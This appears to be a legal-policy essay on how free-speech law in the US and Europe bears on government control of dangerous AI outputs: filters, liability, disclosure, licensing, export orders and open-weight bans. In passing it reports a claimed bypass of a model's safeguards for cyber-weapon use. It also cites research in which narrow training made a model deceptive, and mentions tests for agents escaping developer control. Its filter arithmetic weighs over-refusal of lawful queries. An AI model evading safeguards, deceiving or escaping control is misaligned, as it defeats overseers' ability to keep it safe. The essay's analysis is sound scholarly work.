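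*Free Speech Consequentialism* (Goldberg, 2016) argues that judges should weigh the harms of speech sparingly, and only when they resemble harms that conduct causes. Mass poisoning is clearly such a harm, while the spread of a hated opinion mostly isn't. According to Kendrick, the philosopher John Rawls instead thought that only a danger to the democratic order itself could justify suppressing political ideas, because the kind of harm mattered and not just its size. That standard would protect a great deal of alarming propaganda, but it has less bearing on a recipe for poison, which isn't a political idea.

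### Weighing severity openly in Europe

European judges can consider severity more directly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". It allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety and preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its purpose. It considers how serious the danger is, how much speech is lost and how heavy the penalty is. Because Article 10 mentions receiving information, a user could bring a claim without proving that a chatbot's answer is somebody's speech.

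The *Spycatcher* case shows this approach working well. In 1986 British courts stopped two newspapers from reporting the allegations of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. The Strasbourg court held in 1991 that the orders were justified until July 1987, when Wright's book came out in the United States. After that the allegations were no longer secret, and keeping the orders in place violated Article 10. The judges could change their answer as the facts changed, and that flexibility would be useful when a recipe has leaked from one model to another.

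*Zana v. Turkey* (1997) shows the risk. Mehdi Zana, a former mayor of Diyarbakır, told journalists that he supported the Kurdistan Workers' Party but not massacres, and that anyone can make mistakes. A Turkish court sentenced him to a year in prison. The Strasbourg court held, by 12 votes to 8, that this did not violate his freedom of expression, mainly because the interview appeared while the group was killing civilians in the region. Under *Brandenburg*, an American court would almost certainly have protected him. As with Schenck's leaflet, the severity of the surrounding violence counted against words that probably added little to it.

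British law goes further than any American statute by making it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. In 2011 an English appeals court upheld the conviction of Terence Brown, who had sold discs of instructions for bombs and poisons and said his motive was commercial. That motive might have protected him from conviction under the American section 842(p), which depends on what the seller intended or knew.

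*Limits to Terror Speech in the UK and USA* (2020) suggests that the American test may favour the speaker too much, while Article 10 arguably allows too much interference with speech. It proposes a compromise. Some American judges have moved a little in that direction. Shiffrin's *Qualified Absolutism* notes that Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan have used something like proportionality. In *Alvarez*, which concerned a false claim to a medal, they asked whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits.

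The European Court of Human Rights would probably uphold a ban on nerve agent recipes, and it might also uphold a moderate buffer zone. But to assess proportionality, the judges would still have to decide, without the missing evidence, whether the rule saves five lives a year or one every twenty years. They usually give the government the benefit of the doubt on national security.

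## Forms of government control and how closely each fits the danger

A government that considers the danger serious enough to act on could ban particular answers, make companies pay for harm afterwards, make them disclose how they manage risks, test or license models before release, or limit who may use a model and copy its weights. These controls differ greatly in how much lawful speech they keep from the public. No court has yet ruled on any of them in a case about catastrophic outputs, but precedents suggest how courts would rule on each.

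| Control | What it restricts | When it acts | Likely result under strict scrutiny | Under intermediate scrutiny | Under the "legitimate interest" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on specified answers | Those answers and any buffer zone | When the model answers | A narrow ban might survive; a buffer zone probably wouldn't | Both could survive with good evidence | Survives |
| Liability after harm | Nothing directly, but companies refuse more questions to avoid paying | After the harm | Survives mainly where the company knew of the danger | Could survive for careless design | Survives |
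| Disclosure duties | No answers; they add to what the company must say | Before and after release | Often fails | Plain facts usually survive | Doesn't apply, because the company is the speaker |
| Testing or licensing | Every answer, until the government approves the model | Before release | Very hard to defend | Could survive with clear standards and deadlines | Survives |
| Limits on access or weights | Who may use or copy the model | Before or during use | Hard to defend if many lawful users lose access | Could survive if people can still use the model in other ways | Survives |

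### Tear gas, rat poison and a million refusals

Salib would match the penalty to the danger. The law could make a company keep a model off the market, or even destroy it, if the model regularly gave highly dangerous answers. For a model that occasionally gave mildly dangerous ones, the company might pay a penalty for each. The law would need a buffer zone of these milder answers, such as help with making tear gas or rat poison, because any safeguard can fail.

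The buffer zone might fail narrow tailoring because the law would restrict answers that aren't themselves dangerous in order to stop ones that are. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government used nearly the same reasoning to defend a ban on computer-generated images that looked like child pornography, arguing in part that prosecutors had trouble telling them from real photographs. The Supreme Court replied that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

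Mark and Scher point to a more helpful precedent, *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida bars judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign donations. The Court upheld the rule under strict scrutiny, even against a candidate who had only signed a mass mailing, which puts little pressure on anyone. It said that a law must be narrowly tailored but need not be perfectly tailored, so some margin for error is acceptable. However, the Court stressed that judicial elections are unusual.

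Intermediate scrutiny allows a wider margin, but even under that standard, Salib advises legislators to focus on material help with "especially dangerous compounds" and not restrict education. Rat poison hardly fits that description, so the buffer zone is in some tension with this advice.

Even a very accurate filter can greatly burden lawful users. Suppose people send a company's models a billion queries, including 100 that ask for an answer that could help cause a catastrophe. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous queries and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest would stop 99 dangerous answers and about a million lawful ones, or roughly 10,000 lawful answers for each dangerous one.

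Those mistakes would mostly affect people asking about chemistry and biology. If ten million of the queries were on those subjects and all the mistakes fell among them, one in ten of those queries would go unanswered.

A milder filter might catch 90 percent of the dangerous queries and wrongly block 0.01 percent of the others. It would stop 90 dangerous answers and about 100,000 lawful ones. Switching to the stricter filter stops nine more dangerous answers but blocks 900,000 more lawful ones. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger could offer the milder filter as a less restrictive alternative. The government would reply that the milder filter lets ten dangerous answers through instead of one. That reply is strong if each of those answers has a real chance of leading to an attack, and weak if nearly all of them go to teenagers who are only curious.

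Removing the buffer zone from the statute wouldn't solve this. A company facing heavy penalties for the 100 catastrophic answers would still need a filter and would probably choose a strict one. In *Smith*, the bookseller case, the Supreme Court took account of the lawful books that a nervous bookseller would stop selling. A court might likewise take account of the million refusals, even if the law mentioned only nerve agents.

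In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Barthold says that most current proposals are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. However, Barthold's examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, and the government's interest in those bans is much weaker than its interest in preventing mass poisoning.

### Making companies pay afterwards

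Liability lets a company offer any answer but makes it pay if somebody gets hurt. This fits ordinary harms well, because the company pays only for answers that did damage and can decide how to prevent them. Advocates of earlier action reply that liability can't deter a harm too large for any company to pay for. Salib therefore wants some rules to apply before release. Salib also thinks that companies almost certainly spend too little on safety, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Salib's model for a remedy is emissions standards, which push carmakers to develop cleaner engines without telling them how.

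The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Salib cites, thinks courts could adapt liability to catastrophic risks. One of his ideas is to charge extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a careless practice causes a thousand minor accidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make the company pay, on average, for the catastrophe as well. The company would have to start paying before a catastrophe, while it still had money.

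Courts could make a company whose model causes a small accident also pay for the larger disaster it risked. This could work for agents that break into computers, since they will probably cause many small accidents before a large one. It would work badly for an engineered virus if the first serious accident were the epidemic. The First Amendment could also be an obstacle if outputs are protected speech. *Gertz* lets defamation plaintiffs recover compensation when a speaker was careless, but punitive damages generally require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A court might require similar proof before making a company pay for a disaster that its chatbot's answer didn't cause.

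### Making companies publish what they know

Disclosure duties don't restrict a model's outputs. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Members of Congress have introduced a bill on training data and methods.

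Disclosure laws raise a separate First Amendment problem because they compel a company to speak. The company itself has to write the document, so the problem exists whether or not a model's output is anyone's speech. Salib's argument therefore doesn't protect these laws, even though they restrict the public less than any other control.

xAI challenged AB 2013 as it took effect at the start of 2026. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain, the result may depend on which of three tests the courts apply. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that tell someone what to say. Compelled commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale, can qualify for intermediate scrutiny. An easier test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention the costs that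 losing clients might owe. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they reasonably serve a substantial interest and aren't too burdensome.

In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of training data. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI argued that the law's actual purpose was to eliminate bias in training data, but its evidence was a supporter's testimony, and the statute doesn't require companies to discuss bias. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test because the law wasn't correcting misleading advertisements. He said it was too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI's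 appeal was still pending in June.

The appeals court that will decide the case has repeatedly ruled against laws that require companies to give their judgements. It blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. It also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. But it upheld a city's requirement that shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines.

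SB 53 contains both kinds of duty. Publishing a safety framework that a company already follows is close to stating a fact, and the appeals court has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies. The duty to report on catastrophic risk is more like the one in the children's law, because the company must judge how dangerous its own product is, and experts disagree about dangers such as loss of control. California's best defense is that a company may report that it considers the risk tiny, whereas the cancer warnings made sellers repeat a claim they rejected.

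If a disclosure law survives, customers, journalists and legislators can see what a company is doing and may press it to do more, but the law itself doesn't stop a dangerous release. Governments also need the disclosed information to write any of the stricter rules well.

### What happened in June 2026

The federal government had few formal rules when it tried a much stricter control in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued early that month, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

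A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something stronger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his essay on AI policy, which argued that officials should be able to "block or deter" the release of a frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

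According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

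The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It added that the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right, the order achieved little, because anyone could find those flaws with another model. No court has examined either account.

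On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control statutes. Anthropic's models came back on July 1, and Legion dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The courts never decided whether the order was legal.

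### Whether using a model is an export

The letter told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence. The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on a single company immediately and privately, and has often done so to stop chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

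Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreigner. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology important to national security. The statute fits better, but the government still had to show that using Fable involves an export.

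Under the export rules, a company that releases technology to a foreigner in the United States has "exported" it. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

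The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

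Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which export law would control outputs. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore be technology, and giving it to a foreigner might be an export. This control would fit the danger much better than a ban on the whole model, because it would not cover harmless answers, such as those about poetry or tax. But the letter named the models, not particular answers. The theory would also revive the dispute in *Bernstein* over whether the government can require an export licence for scientific information.

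Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address dangerous outputs. An American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who was trying to fix the safeguards could not. The government could say it never asked Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it knew or should have known that the company couldn't tell which customers were American. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably ask why the government hadn't allowed time for a narrower solution.

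### A power that could punish a critic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government before the order. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label effectively barred government agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic until a court suspended it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in that case, calls the label unconstitutional retaliation.

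EFF thinks hostility to Anthropic may also have motivated the export order, since the government imposed no such controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order. This is good reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the motive, because officials who disliked Anthropic could also have believed a credible warning about its model. EFF's broader point is that export controls are easy to abuse when officials can impose them on one company without published standards, and that is true whatever the motive for this order was.

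In the Cato Institute article *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) likewise warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. A company that could suddenly lose its best product has a reason to keep officials happy. It might soften its model's answers about the president without anyone ordering it to, and users would have no order to challenge in court.

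Conner calls the system that has followed "de facto" licensing. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government had still not published its testing framework in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Calling this arrangement voluntary may not protect it in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban anything, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what action they had taken. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional informal censorship. An AI company that remembers June 12 might feel similar pressure when officials ask it to delay a model, but to win in court it would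 have to show that the officials threatened it rather than just asked.

### What a film censor has to do

A formal licensing law would at least have published rules, but it would also be a prior restraint if outputs are protected speech. The main precedent on how to run such a system is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it admitted the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system had too few safeguards against mistaken or endless censorship.

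Mark and Scher draw four requirements from *Freedman* and later cases:

- The law must set clear standards for approving or refusing a licence.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must justify a refusal.

The June 12 order would do badly on all of these. Nobody published a standard that Fable had failed, and the letter took effect immediately with no end date. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic also had to seek a licence, whereas under *Freedman* the government would have had to justify the ban.

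A better law might list the weapons and attacks that testers may ask the model about, give them 30 days to finish, and let the company release the model if they miss the deadline. To delay a release further, the government would have to show a judge its evidence. The judge could also let the company release the model with certain answers blocked, which would keep most lawful answers available.

Mark and Scher are fairly confident that courts would accept a licensing system with these safeguards, because they see it as different from an outright ban on publication like the one in the Pentagon Papers case. That seems too optimistic if outputs are fully protected. The censors in *Freedman* were looking for obscenity, which the government may ban. Procedural safeguards help ensure that a censor stops only speech the government may ban, but they don't give it the power to ban protected speech.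 The government would still have to show that a ban on the dangerous answers satisfies strict scrutiny.

The *Freedman* safeguards may not be necessary if the licence has nothing to do with content. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without all of these safeguards, because the city was concerned with crowding and damage, not with what people said. Mark and Scher think some safety tests could qualify for the same treatment, such as tests of whether an agent tries to escape its developer's control. A test of whether a model explains nerve agents would be less likely to qualify, because it depends on what the answer says.

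Testing can also affect answers that nobody meant to restrict. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects, and other research suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. Retraining a model to pass a weapons test might therefore accidentally change the model's answers about politics. This is a reason to check for such changes before requiring the training, though it doesn't make the test censorship.

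A licensing agency would need a new statute. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has clear authority to license frontier models. The government's standards institute can only recommend standards, and the president's emergency powers over industrial production exist to secure supplies for defence. Mark and Scher also worry that agencies make rules much more slowly than companies improve models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, also published their paper as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). It describes the paper as a starting point rather than the final word, because the subject is outside the organisation's expertise.

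### Identity checks and copies nobody can recall

Limiting who gets an answer can fit the danger better than banning the answer. In the filter example, suppose identifiable researchers and doctors sent 900,000 of the million lawful queries that the filter blocked. A law that let the company answer these people after checking their credentials would cut the wrongful refusals to 100,000. If none of the 100 dangerous queries came from people who could pass the check, the filter would stop as many dangerous queries as before.

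Checking users' credentials would reduce their privacy. Corliss Lamont won his case because the government could not require him to ask for his magazine, and a chemist may not want to be on a list of people interested in toxins. This objection is weaker if the company keeps the list and checks credentials for only a few subjects. Students and amateurs without credentials would still lose access to those subjects.

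Checks of this kind work only while the model stays on the company's computers. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right points. An obvious one is before publication. Existing export rules mostly exclude software that is already widely available, so publishing the weights could exempt a model from them.

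A ban on publishing weights would do more harm than it might seem to. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, says that models anyone can download, inspect and modify let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without training their own or paying the highest prices. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, so it has an interest in their spread, but the benefits are real. Companies also disagree about how much regulation would amount to a ban. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good.

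Whether a ban is a prior restraint depends on whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher, like Rozenshtein, think weights probably aren't speech, but expect more protection for the training programs that people write, read and discuss. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. That is sensible, since a deadline for licensing decisions and a right to go to court would burden the government little if weights turned out not to be speech, and might save the law if they were.

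A ban on releasing a model's weights would be more likely to survive intermediate scrutiny than a ban on the model itself, because people could still get the model's answers from the company. Thorlin (2026) nevertheless finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. Congress could forbid Americans to download them, but that would restrict receiving foreign material much as the law in *Lamont* did, at least if the weights or their outputs count as speech. Law-abiding universities and businesses would obey the ban, but someone planning a chemical attack would have little reason to.
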